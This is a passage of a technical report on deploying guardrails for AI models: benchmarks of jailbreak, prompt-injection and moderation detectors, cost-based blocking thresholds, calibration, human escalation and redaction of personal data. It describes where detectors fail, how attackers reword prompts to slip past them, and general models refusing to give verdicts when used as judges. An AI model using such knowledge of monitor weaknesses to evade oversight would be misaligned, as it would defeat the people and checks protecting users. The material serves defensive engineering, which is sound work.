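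Part of the speed advantage comes from where the systems ran. On content moderation, specialised detectors were about three times faster among systems called over the network, compared with five times across all systems. On the jailbreak and injection tests, the ratio between the two groups' medians reaches 37, but four of the five specialised detectors ran locally and all the general models ran remotely. The benchmark also reports only mean delays, which can hide slow cases. PIGuard's mean of 0.21 seconds combines about 0.03 seconds on five collections with 1.1 seconds on the sixth, which has long prompts.

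Costs depend on how an operator runs the detector. Checking the assistant's 1,000,000 daily requests one at a time with Qwen3Guard would keep more than two H100s busy and cost about $129 a day, twice as much as gpt-oss-120b. Running them in batches of up to 512 on a cheaper A100 GPU would cost about $4 a day for the computation, but each request would wait for its batch. An operator who reserved that GPU all day at the benchmark's price of $1.50 an hour would pay $36.

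Settings can also change the ranking. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "Controversial", and its 94.9% detection rate counts that label as harmful. Counting only "unsafe" verdicts would lower the rate to 82.3%. For general models, a longer instruction raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on input moderation from 74.5% to 84.5%, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. Waibl and colleagues used the shorter instruction for every model.

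A general model may also refuse to judge a prompt. gpt-oss-20b gave no usable verdict on 19.7% of the input-moderation prompts, and the published error rates exclude those cases. Anthropic's safety classifiers sometimes stopped a prompt before Claude could label it, and the benchmark counts these stops as harmful verdicts. Without these stops, Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate on jailbreaks would be 3.5% instead of 14.4%. An operator who uses a provider's model as a detector is therefore also subject to that provider's guardrails.

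Results also change over time. Between two runs about six months apart, Lakera Guard's false-positive rate on everyday requests rose from 16.0% to 20.3%, most likely because the vendor updated it. GPT-5.2's detection rate on the same set fell by 4.3 percentage points, and Waibl and colleagues could not identify why.

The benchmark contains no live traffic, no attacks spread over several turns and no agent tool calls, so its scores don't measure whether a detector would stop the assistant from emailing invoices to a stranger. Its moderation prompts are mostly short and almost all in English.

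### Three other comparisons

*CircleGuardBench* comes from White Circle, a company that offers its own guard models. It tests detectors on 17 categories of harm, with jailbreak versions of the harmful requests, and combines accuracy and speed into one score. The accuracy part multiplies F1 scores, each of which combines a detector's precision and detection rate. Even a perfectly accurate detector can score no more than 0.7 if it exceeds the acceptable time. White Circle says its two models outperform ShieldGemma, PromptGuard and OpenAI's tools on all key metrics.

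A single score is convenient, but it depends on White Circle's judgment of how much extra accuracy justifies a second of delay. The speed penalty would hardly matter to an operator who checks documents overnight, but it might be too small for a voice assistant. Waibl and colleagues kept their four measures separate for this reason.

Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* also comes from a vendor. It covers 24 systems in six categories, including jailbreaks, personal data and hallucination, and lists the company's own products as best for jailbreaks and personal data. In its announcement, Guardrails AI (2025) calls itself a top performer and advises buyers to put low latency first in interactive products. Some of the delays in the index look wrong. Its hallucination table gives 4.2651 ms for the company's ProvenanceLLM and 0.5270 ms for a Microsoft service. Those numbers would be much more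 believable in seconds. If they are in seconds, an operator who took the unit literally would underestimate the delay a thousandfold.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) is a vendor-independent comparison by researchers at two German research institutes and a Chinese university. It pairs 417 harmful prompts with 417 harmless ones on the same topics to measure false positives, and concludes that filters still need a better balance between catching attacks and sparing harmless requests. It does not measure delay or cost, so an operator with a time limit can't use it to judge whether a filter is fast enough.

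False-positive rates from these comparisons should not be combined in one table, because the harmless prompts differ. A detector that reacts to dangerous topics would do badly on the pairs from Xin and colleagues and well on BELLS-O's everyday requests, while one that reacts to odd formatting might do the reverse. The comparisons partly agree on which detectors are weak. The three products that White Circle says it beats also trail the leaders in BELLS-O, although the versions may differ. But the 33 systems in BELLS-O include no models from White Circle or Guardrails AI, so its results cannot confirm either vendor's claim to lead.

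### Choosing from a Pareto frontier

Usually no detector is best on all four measures, but a detector can be ruled out if another one dominates it, meaning the other is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The detectors that no other detector dominates form the Pareto frontier.

On input moderation, Qwen3Guard beats gpt-oss-120b and Ministral 3B on detection, false alarms and delay. Among these three, both general models still stay on the frontier because they cost less than Qwen3Guard when it handles one request at a time. Qwen3Guard would beat both on all four measures if batching brought its cost below $0.029 per 1,000 requests while keeping its delay under 0.43 seconds. The benchmark results don't show whether this is possible, because they cover only single prompts and very large batches.

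A detector can be on the frontier and still be unsuitable. ShieldGemma is there because it is the fastest system in the input test, at 0.03 seconds, but it misses more than four in five harmful requests. An operator needs to set limits first, such as a maximum delay and a minimum detection rate, and then compare the detectors that meet them.

Suppose two companies want to detect jailbreaks. One runs a voice assistant and allows 0.25 seconds for the check. The other runs a text assistant for researchers and allows 1.5 seconds. For each company, 1% of the 999,000 harmless daily requests look like jailbreaks because users write role-play or paste in structured files. The last column applies the benchmark's false-positive rates only to those requests.

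| Detector | Mean delay | Detection rate | False-positive rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.03 s | 52% | 31% | 3,100 |
| Lakera Guard | 0.21 s | 95% | 82% | 8,200 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 s | 82% | 7.6% | 760 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.25 s | 91% | 15.9% | 1,600 |

The voice company can use only the first two. If it blocked everything flagged, it would either miss about half of the attacks or stop most of the harmless requests that resemble them. It would probably do better to skip the jailbreak detector and run Qwen3Guard on both requests (0.19 seconds) and answers (0.13 seconds), since a harmful answer may be recognisable even when the request was disguised. The company would have to test whether this works better.

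The text company can use either general model. GPT-5.2 would catch about 90 more of every 1,000 disguised attacks than GPT-5-mini, but would also raise more than 800 extra false alarms a day and cost about $1,050 a day instead of $105. GPT-5-mini looks like the better choice for an assistant that only answers questions, but a company guarding against a rare, catastrophic misuse might reasonably pay for GPT-5.2.

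## Turning a score into an action

If the text company receives 1,000 disguised attacks a day and blocks whatever its detector flags, then, ignoring fees, GPT-5.2 is a better choice than GPT-5-mini only when a miss does more than about nine times as much harm as a false block. The relative harm of a miss and a false block also determines where to set the threshold on a single detector.

### The cost-minimising rule

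Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, F the cost of a false block (not the false-positive rate, as in an earlier formula) and M the cost of a miss. Correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking a request then has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and allowing it has an expected cost of pM. Blocking is cheaper when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

block when p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false block, the threshold for blocking a request is a 1/201 chance that it is harmful, or about 0.5%. An operator who follows this rule will block requests that are 99% likely to be harmless. Blocking 1,000 such requests produces 990 false blocks, while allowing them produces 10 misses, which are as bad as 2,000 false blocks.

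By the same reasoning, the invented assistant's detector is more useful than its precision of 8.7% suggests. If a miss does as much harm as 200 false blocks, then blocking everything the detector flags results in 9,990 false blocks and 50 misses a day, which together do as much harm as 19,990 false blocks. Allowing everything would do as much harm as 200,000. Blocking the flagged requests is better than allowing them as long as a miss does more harm than about 10.5 false blocks, even though more than 91% of the blocks are wrong.

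*StateComp* (2026) derives the same threshold for a different decision, when an AI agent can safely compress its record of earlier steps, and adds a formula for the cost of choosing the wrong action:

extra cost = (F + M) × |p − threshold|

Mistakes close to the threshold therefore add little expected loss. With M at 200, blocking a request that has a 0.4% chance of being harmful adds only 0.2 to the expected loss compared with allowing it, whereas allowing one that has a 2% chance adds 3 compared with blocking it.

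### Adding a reviewer

Suppose the operator can also send a request to a reviewer, either a person or a slower model, at a cost E that covers the review and the user's wait. If the reviewer never makes mistakes, escalation is cheapest when E is below both pM and (1 − p)F:

escalate when E / M < p < 1 − E / F

With F = 1, M = 200 and E = 0.1, the operator should allow requests with a probability of harm below 0.05%, block those above 90% and escalate everything in between. The table shows the expected loss from each action, including review by someone who misjudges 5% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones.

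| Probability of harm | Allow | Block | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 8.7% | 17.40 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.02 |
| 95% | 190.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 9.60 |

If m is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer lets through, and f the share of harmless ones that the reviewer blocks, the calculation for the last column is:

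cost of escalating = E + p × m × M + (1 − p) × f × F

If the reviewer errs on 5% of requests, the band for escalation shrinks to between 0.08% and 7.8%. The upper limit falls so far because each harmful request the reviewer lets through costs 200. The assistant's flagged requests, at 8.7%, are now just above the band, so the operator would do better to block them all than to send them to this reviewer. If the reviewer missed only 1% of harmful requests, the upper limit would rise to 29% and review would be worthwhile again.

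Reviewers may also have too little time for every request in the band. A review saves the most at the threshold between allowing and blocking, here 0.5%, because both automatic actions cost about 1 there. With a perfect reviewer, it saves nothing at 90%. When capacity is short, the operator can raise E in the formula until the number of escalations fits. An E of 0.5 narrows the band to between 0.25% and 50%, and an E of 0.9 to between 0.45% and 10%. It may seem natural to review the highest scores first, but those are the requests the operator can most safely block without review. (Staffing the queue is a separate problem, since flags arrive unevenly.)

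### Why the score has to be a probability

The rule works only if a score of 0.005 means a 0.5% chance of harm. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), one classifier was underconfident. The paper sets a cost of 1 for sending a support ticket to a person and 5 for routing it to the wrong team, so automatic routing is the better choice when the classifier is at least 80% likely to be right. On the calibration data, the classifier's average cost was 0.537 with the threshold at 0.80 and 0.461 with it at 0.60, so it must have been right on more than 80% of the tickets it scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

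Even a detector with accurate probabilities on a test set can give wrong ones in live traffic, where harmful requests are much rarer. With s for the score, a detector calibrated on a half-harmful test set and b for the live base rate, the correction is:

live odds of harm = s / (1 − s) × b / (1 − b)

For the invented assistant, a score of 0.5 means a 0.1% chance of harm, and the 0.5% threshold corresponds to a score of about 0.83. An operator who entered 0.005 as the score threshold would block far too much. The correction assumes that only the mix of harmful and harmless requests has changed, and not what they look like.

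### How well calibrated guard models are

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, the probability that the detector gives to its chosen label, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of predictions that were right:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of predictions in bin k and N is the total. Suppose 900 predictions average 98% confidence and 95% of them are right, and another 100 average 70% confidence and 60% of them are right. The ECE is then 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.7 percentage points.

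Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, which appeared at ICLR 2025. On requests, average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 4.4% to 33.8% depending on the dataset. Several models gave most of their predictions a confidence above 90%. On jailbreak prompts, the six models tested had ECEs between 35% and 69%. The results also suggest that the models are mainly overconfident that content is safe, which is the more damaging kind of overconfidence under the cost rule. On one dataset, the original Llama Guard missed 60.9% of harmful requests and flagged 2.4% of harmless ones.

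Newer guard models are better calibrated on ordinary prompts but not on unfamiliar formats. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4% to 8% for the smallest Qwen3Guard on four sets of prompts, but 49% on records of agents' actions. Every public guardrail they tested exceeded 30% on at least one format outside its training. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained separate models to estimate whether a guardrail's verdict was right. On datasets held back from training, the best of these models still had an ECE of about 21%, though their scores were useful for ranking verdicts. Faulkner and colleagues therefore advise operators to choose thresholds from measured error rates rather than from the predicted probabilities.

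A low ECE would not be enough either. Liu and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins, so "safe" verdicts with a 0.1% and a 5% chance of harm fall into the same bin, even though the cost rule allows the first request and blocks the second. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) describes a variant that puts the same number of predictions in each bin, which better separates scores that are close together. But an operator mainly needs to know whether the probabilities are right near the threshold.

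### Recalibrating on local traffic

Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, divides the model's raw outputs by a number T before converting them to probabilities. With T = 2, a confidence of 98% becomes 88%. The ranking of requests by score stays the same, so temperature scaling cannot improve the trade-off between detection and false alarms. It helps only when the operator uses the score as a probability.

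Liu and colleagues fitted one T on XSTest, a set of harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them, and compared it with a T fitted on 100 examples from the same collection as the test data. The table gives the ECE on requests.

| Model | No scaling | T from XSTest | T from 100 matching examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
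| Llama Guard 3 | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |

Matching examples helped much more, but the remaining error is far too large for a threshold of 0.5%. A single T cannot correct a detector that is overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. It also stops working when the traffic changes after fitting. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), fitting T on clear satellite images changed the ECE on cloudy ones only from 0.400 to 0.403. In Pham and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar formats, temperature scaling left an average ECE of 18.5%, compared with 7.9% for a method that penalised miscalibration during training. With that training, their model sent 22% to 27% of cases to review, compared with about 58% to 66% without it.

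A more flexible method, isotonic regression, replaces each score with the share of similar-scoring requests that reviewers found harmful, constrained so that it never falls as the score rises. This method needs a lot of data. *UCCI* (2026) gives a theoretical bound on its calibration error that shrinks with the cube root of the number of examples, so halving the bound takes eight times as many examples. Operators can save effort by labelling mostly requests that score near the threshold. If reviewers read 2,000 requests from a narrow band of scores and find 10 harmful, the estimate for that band is 0.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 0.9%.

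The operator has to recalibrate after a detector update or a change in users. Attackers also change their wording on purpose, and recalibrating on past traffic cannot prevent the system from treating an attack that scores close to zero like harmless requests with the same score.

### Fixing the false-positive rate instead

The main alternative requires neither a calibrated probability nor an estimate of the harm a miss causes. The operator decides what share of harmless requests the control may flag, say 0.1%, scores a sample of harmless traffic, and sets the threshold at the score that only 0.1% of the sample exceeds. That threshold then determines the detection rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) links this approach to Neyman-Pearson classification, an older statistical method that limits one kind of error and minimises the other.

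Harmless traffic is plentiful, but the calibration sample has to be free of attacks and large enough. On the invented assistant, 0.1% of unlabelled requests are attacks. If these stay in the sample, those with high scores use up part of the 0.1% allowance for flagging harmless requests and raise the threshold, so the control flags fewer harmless requests than the limit permits and misses attacks it could have caught. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between keeping to a limit on average, over repeated draws of the calibration sample, and keeping to it with a stated confidence. For a limit of 0.1%, the weaker, average guarantee needs at least 999 harmless examples and 95% confidence needs at least 2,995, close to the 3,000 given by the rule of three.

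*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applied a limit of the weaker kind to phishing detection. For Claude Sonnet 4, it reduced the false-positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8% and the detection rate from 93.8% to 87.5%. If 2% of emails are phishing, this is an improvement only if a missed phishing email does less harm than about 25 false blocks. If 0.1% are phishing, the threshold rises to about 507 false blocks. The guarantee requires future harmless emails to resemble those in the sample. Claude returned only 10 or 11 different scores, so rescaling them could not separate emails that shared a score.

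Anthropic's cascade has two classifiers, and the second, which uses more computation, checks only the traffic that the first flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the developers set the second classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations when used alone. They set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red teams, and at that threshold about 10% of traffic went to the second classifier. The first classifier's threshold can be much lower because its false alarms only add computation.

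### Thresholds in COGNIT-Guard

*COGNIT-Guard* combines a penalty on false alarms with a limit on delay. A fast classifier screens each prompt on an ordinary processor. If its confidence is below a threshold θ, a larger model with 322 million parameters makes the decision. The threshold therefore controls escalation, not blocking. The developer chooses θ on validation data by solving:

minimise (error rate + γ × share of prompts falsely flagged), subject to mean delay ≤ limit

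The weight γ is greater than 1, but the paper does not give its value. The paper refers to "explicit" false-positive constraints, but this formula sets no maximum false-positive rate, so a large enough reduction in misses could justify any number of false alarms.

The data consist of 3,551 distinct Chinese prompts, including legal questions, compliance queries and attacks. On a test set of 607 prompts, the larger model, run alone, flagged one of 238 harmless prompts (0.42%, with a 95% interval from 0.07% to 2.34%). It missed six of 369 violations and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.12%. But the fast classifier, whose confidence triggers escalation, had an ECE of 13.11%.

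With θ at 0.70, a live test of the two models together produced no false positives on 48 harmless prompts, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 7%. A larger offline test gave a false-positive rate of 2.52% at the same θ. Raising θ to 0.80 reduced that rate to zero but increased the share of prompts sent to the larger model from 8% to a third. An operator with a hard limit of 1% on false positives would have reason to doubt the 0.70 setting. The delay limit applies to the mean, so individual prompts can exceed it. The live average was 41.6 ms, under the 50 ms that the paper describes as typical, but escalated prompts averaged 89 ms.

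The results also did not carry over to other subjects. On a general Chinese safety benchmark, a version retrained with some general examples wrongly flagged 19.84% of harmless items.

### When the cost of a miss is disputed or catastrophic

If one manager thinks a miss is as bad as 20 false blocks and another thinks it is as bad as 20,000, the cost rule gives thresholds of 4.8% and 0.005%. At 20,000, the invented assistant's operator would have to block even the requests that the detector passed, because about one in 19,800 of them is harmful. This would amount to shutting down the service, which may be right for some products, but a rough guess at M is a weak basis for that decision.

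A false-positive limit lets the managers agree on how much disruption users should bear without agreeing on M, but it still implies a value of M. If reviewers find that 2% of requests just above the threshold are harmful, the operator is treating a miss as 49 times as bad as a false block. That ratio might be reasonable for a leaked phone number, but it would be indefensible for help with a biological weapon, and the managers would not see from the fixed limit that they had chosen it.

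Where a missed attack would be catastrophic, the operator can limit misses instead. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a method for doing this with general models that give a verdict but no score. The method searches for a system prompt that lets through as many harmless requests as possible while keeping the missed-attack rate below a limit with a stated confidence. That confidence applies only to attacks like those in the calibration data, and someone planning a catastrophe has a strong incentive to try a different kind.

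*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) limits the share of harmful items among those allowed. Its method tests candidate thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first one where the calibration data can't show with 90% confidence that the harmful share is within the limit. On test data, the harmful share exceeded the limit in 7.8% of settings with this method, and in roughly half when scores were simply treated as probabilities. But the limits ranged from 5% to 50%, and the invented assistant would meet even the 5% limit if it allowed everything. Showing with 90% confidence that fewer than 0.01% of allowed requests are harmful would take about 23,000 labelled requests, none of them harmful.

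For ordinary harms, the cost rule with a range of values for M is the better starting point, because the operator must then state how bad a miss would be. A false-positive limit is a useful second check. For catastrophic harms, a limit on misses is closer to what the operator wants, but it cannot replace continued red teaming.

### The safety margin

A safety margin is a band of probably harmless content that the operator deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful requests slip through. With a threshold of 0.5%, the margin runs from 0.5% to 50%, where requests are more likely to be harmless than harmful. False blocks in the margin are part of the policy, and a more accurate detector would reduce them by moving requests out of the band. Anthropic has used such a margin for its Claude Fable 5 model.

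Uncertainty about the probabilities can justify widening it. In the recalibration example, the band with an estimated 0.5% chance of harm might have a true chance of 0.3% or 0.9%. Blocking it when the true figure is 0.3% adds about 0.4 to the expected loss per request, while allowing it when the true figure is 0.9% adds about 0.8. The difference slightly favours blocking, but an operator who adds a further margin at every stage can end up with a far stricter control than anyone intended. It is better to choose the margin once, at the final threshold, and record the reason.

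### One threshold or many

A single threshold treats every miss and every false block as equally serious. The table shows how the cost rule would separate four cases, using invented values for M and a false-block cost of 1.

| Case | Cost of a miss | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| Saving a draft that the user can delete | 5 | 17% |
| Abusive language in an answer | 20 | 4.8% |
| Email to an outside address | 200 | 0.5% |
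| Permanent deletion of shared files | 2,000 | 0.05% |

Tool calls differ mainly in whether someone can undo the action. A reliable undo function lowers M and so raises the threshold. But *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) notes that a rollback can also offset the harm from a false rejection when an agent works ahead while a check runs. That lowers F, which allows a lower threshold.

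The harm from a false block can also differ between user groups. If a false block harms a security engineer five times as much as other users, her threshold rises from 0.5% to 2.4%. The operator needs to verify her role before applying the higher threshold, because an attacker could claim to be a security engineer.

Groups may also need different score thresholds because the same score can indicate a different probability of harm in each group. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests guard models on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, F1 for ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1, well below the usual 0.5. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that when small models pass uncertain queries to larger ones, the best thresholds give the small model the same chance of error at the threshold for every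 class, even if the threshold scores differ. For guardrails, this suggests that when the consequences of errors are equal across groups, operators should set each group's threshold at the same probability of harm.

The case for one threshold is mainly practical. Setting a separate threshold for every combination of ten harm categories, five user groups and two kinds of tool action would mean 100 thresholds. Checking a false-positive limit of 0.1% for each with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 harmless examples in total, and most of the rarer combinations would never yield enough. False alarms also add up across categories, as they do across separate checks. A single threshold is also much easier for an engineer to explain when a user complains.

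An operator could reasonably start with one threshold for text and a stricter one for irreversible tool actions, where errors have obviously different consequences. Further thresholds are worth adding only where labelled local traffic shows that errors in a category or group have clearly different consequences, or that the same score clearly means something different there.

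## Redacting part of a message instead of blocking it

Blocking stops a whole message. When the risk lies in a few words, such as the bank account number on an invoice, a control can remove those words and let the rest through. A mistaken redaction usually disrupts the user less than a false block, so a control that weighs the consequences of its mistakes can redact at a lower probability of harm than it would need to block. But a message can contain many sensitive items, and the control has to find all of them.

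### From detection to restoration

Suppose an employee writes to the office assistant: "Maria Keller owes Tom Okafor €900. Write to Maria Keller at maria.keller@example.com." The operator does not want names or email addresses to reach the outside company that runs the model.

The detector first finds each sensitive span, the exact stretch of text to redact, and gives it a type, such as person or email address. Spans can overlap, as when a name detector marks "maria.keller" inside an email address. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the span that starts first, or the longer one if both start at the same place. The control then replaces each span. The table shows what the model would receive under five replacement methods.

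| Method | Altered message |
|---|---|
| Deletion | owes €900. Write to at . |
| Fixed mask | [REDACTED] owes [REDACTED] €900. Write to [REDACTED] at [REDACTED]. |
| Typed placeholder | [PERSON] owes [PERSON] €900. Write to [PERSON] at [EMAIL]. |
| Consistent pseudonym | Anna Weiss owes David Mensah €900. Write to Anna Weiss at anna.weiss@example.net. |
| Reversible token | [PERSON_1] owes [PERSON_2] €900. Write to [PERSON_1] at [EMAIL_1]. |

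With the first three methods, the model cannot determine whether the letter should go to the debtor or the creditor. Pseudonyms and numbered tokens keep the two distinct. The control can reverse a token because it keeps a private table that links [PERSON_1] to Maria Keller, and it can keep a similar table for pseudonyms.

Giving each person a consistent token is harder than it looks. In Yashwant's system, "ANDRE KOWALCZYK" and "Andre Kowalczyk" share a token, but "Andre" alone gets a different one, so a model could reasonably take "Andre" for a second person.

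Finally, the application sends the altered text and, if the reader is allowed to see the original values, puts them back into the answer. Maria's name can go back to the employee who typed it, but the application must not restore another customer's account number that the control removed from an answer. Tools may also need the real value, since an email program cannot send anything to [EMAIL_1]. In that case, the application has to restore the address before the tool call, and any check on the recipient has to use the restored address.

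The private table is itself sensitive. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) keeps it in memory and discards it after each request, so the application cannot restore the answer after a crash. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) encrypts it on the user's device and keeps one for each conversation. It also stores a separate, altered history for the model, because chat applications usually resend earlier turns, and a control that altered only the newest message would send the real names from those turns.

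### Measuring leaks

For redaction, recall is the share of sensitive items that the control removes, and precision is the share of removed items that were in fact sensitive. Operators need both for each type of data, because a high average can hide a type that the detector nearly always misses. They also need the share of documents in which anything leaks. With r for the recall per item and n for the number of items in a document, and assuming that misses are independent:

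share of documents with a leak = 1 − rⁿ

If a detector has 99% recall and its misses are independent, the chance that a document with ten sensitive items leaks at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If 20,000 of the hypothetical assistant's daily requests each contained ten items, about 1,900 would leak at least one. Reducing the share of documents that leak to 1% would take 99.9% recall. If misses cluster in the same documents, fewer documents leak. In the extreme case, the detector misses all ten items in 1% of the documents and none in the rest.

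Misses can also be spread so that every message leaks. Yashwant and colleagues tested a set of fixed patterns on 100 synthetic CVs with nine scored items each. The patterns removed 88.9% of the items, but every CV leaked because each contained the name of one referee, which no pattern could recognise. By the formula, only about 65% of the CVs would have leaked.

The results also depend on how researchers match spans. If a detector marks "Maria" but misses "Keller", a rule that accepts any overlap counts a success, although the surname leaks. A rule that requires exact boundaries counts a miss even if the detector only included an extra comma. Yashwant and colleagues and *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) check for leaks more directly by searching the redacted text for the original values.

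An operator can measure the loss in answer quality by running the same tasks on the original and redacted text and comparing how many answers are correct. Counting how many useful terms remain takes less work. Yashwant's systems kept all 600 business terms in the CVs, but only after the researchers added a list of exceptions. Without it, the name detector flagged "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person's name.

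### How well current detectors find personal data

Microsoft's open-source Presidio combines pattern matching with a language-processing model that recognises names. GLiNER is an open model that looks for whichever types of data its user lists. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, also open, labels every token in one pass. According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), it has 1.5 billion parameters, uses 50 million of them at a time, and covers eight categories: people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, dates, private web addresses, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

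OpenAI reports that its filter has a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 94.0%, counted by token, on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic collection in six languages. With corrections for missing labels, precision rises to 96.8%, but OpenAI made these corrections only for spans that the filter had flagged and the dataset had not, so they could only help the filter's score. OpenAI also had a model review the labelled spans that the filter had missed, but made no corrections from that review because the model agreed with human reviewers only 85% of the time. If the filter also caught 98.0% of whole items, each independently of the others, it would still miss at least one item in about 18% of documents containing ten.

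Independent results are lower and vary widely by document type. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tests the filter and three alternatives without tuning. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on English or mainly English text.

| Text | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General synthetic (AI4Privacy) | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.577 | 0.543 |
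| Customer support (Kiji) | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.349 | 0.420 |
| Financial documents (Gretel) | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.502 | 0.576 |
| Medical consultations (SPY) | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.498 | 0.702 |
| Legal questions (SPY) | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.502 | 0.587 |

Some of the drop on medical and legal text comes from the labels. SPY counts only data about the person who wrote the text, so a correctly detected doctor's name counts as an error. The filter's recall on the medical texts was 82%, but its precision was 32%. After OpenAI tuned the filter on 10% of SPY's training data, its token-level F1 rose from 0.545 to 0.962, presumably partly because it learned this rule. The "false-positive rates of 40–55%" that Uppala warns engineers to expect outside finance measure the share of flagged spans that are wrong, not the share of harmless text that the filter flags.

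*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test: 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages with 51 types of personal data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest F1 at 0.636, followed by GPT-4.1 (0.597), Privacy Filter (0.512), GLiNER (0.320) and Presidio (0.195). These scores count any overlap with the correct text as a match. When exact boundaries were required, Privacy Filter's score fell to 0.171. Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive items, such as religion and medical details, and 2% of partial ones, such as the last four digits of a number. Claude found 77% and 84%, respectively. The general models probably did better partly because a prompt can tell them about all 51 types, while Privacy Filter covers only eight.

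These scores don't measure how often a detector would interfere with ordinary chat. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, set each detector's thresholds so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real conversations for each type of data. On the invented assistant, that would be up to about 1,000 messages a day for each type. At this setting, their small model found 97.6% of card numbers in AI4Privacy's data, compared with 68.5% for NVIDIA's version of GLiNER. Privacy Filter found more of the phone numbers in the same data than their model did (94.8% compared with 90.4%), but its median time per text was 174 ms, compared with 20 ms for theirs.

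These recall figures use labels that Hsu and Berlin rewrote. The original labels counted "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. Their model's recall for US Social Security numbers was 92.3% on the new labels and 23.7% on the original ones, even though its output was the same. Two language models acting as judges chose the new labels in about 70% of a sample of such disagreements, so both figures are open to dispute.

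Recall also falls in many languages other than English. On three types of number, Hsu and Berlin's model found all the English examples but only about 65% of those in Hindi and Telugu. For Privacy Filter, OpenAI reports a recall of 94% to 97% across the six languages of PII-Masking-300k, but 80% for Hausa and 86% for Arabic on other synthetic text. Uppala measured the filter's F1 score at 0.03 for Ukrainian and 0.04 for Persian. That test used names in encyclopaedia-style text, and the filter scored only 0.40 even in English. Many of the names presumably belong to public figures, whom the filter is designed to ignore. OpenAI's own test gives 0.895 for Russian. An operator with Ukrainian users can't rely on either result and would need to label some local text.

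### What redaction does to the answer

There is less experimental evidence on how redaction affects answers than on detection. Jathanna compared pseudonyms with typed placeholders on 1,123 queries using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Pseudonyms scored 94.9% and placeholders 81.6%. This supports pseudonyms, but a text can closely resemble the original and still lead to a wrong answer. Yashwant and colleagues cite earlier work by Yermilov and colleagues, which also found that pseudonyms preserved performance on language tasks better than blanket masks. Neither Yashwant's study nor Agyemang's measured the effect on answers.

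Whether a model can still do a task after redaction depends mainly on whether it needs the actual value or only needs to know that one exists. A model can summarise a complaint, draft a letter or extract skills from a CV without the person's name, as long as it can tell the people apart. It cannot find a pharmacy near [ADDRESS_1] or work out someone's age from [DATE_OF_BIRTH_1]. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) examines this problem in maths lessons, where a number that looks like personal data may be part of the exercise. *RedactOR* (2025) warns against replacing every occurrence of a redacted string in medical notes. If a patient is 76 and has a pulse of 76, the control should remove only the age.

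Pseudonyms can do more damage than placeholders when the answer depends on the value. If a control changes the user's city from Lyon to Geneva in a tax question, the model may confidently explain Swiss law. The placeholder [CITY_1] would at least show that the city is missing, so the model could request it. *PII-Bench* (2025) therefore tests whether a system can identify the personal values that a query needs, so that it can mask only the others. A control can also make a value less precise. For restaurant searches and similar queries, Jathanna's system keeps the street and shifts the house number by two to eight.

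### Identification from what remains

Removing every name does not make a text anonymous. Jathanna cites Sweeney's estimate that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of people in the United States. Yashwant's system removes postcodes and dates of birth but keeps the city, employer and job title, because the model needs them to write a profile. A former colleague could probably still recognise the person from those details.

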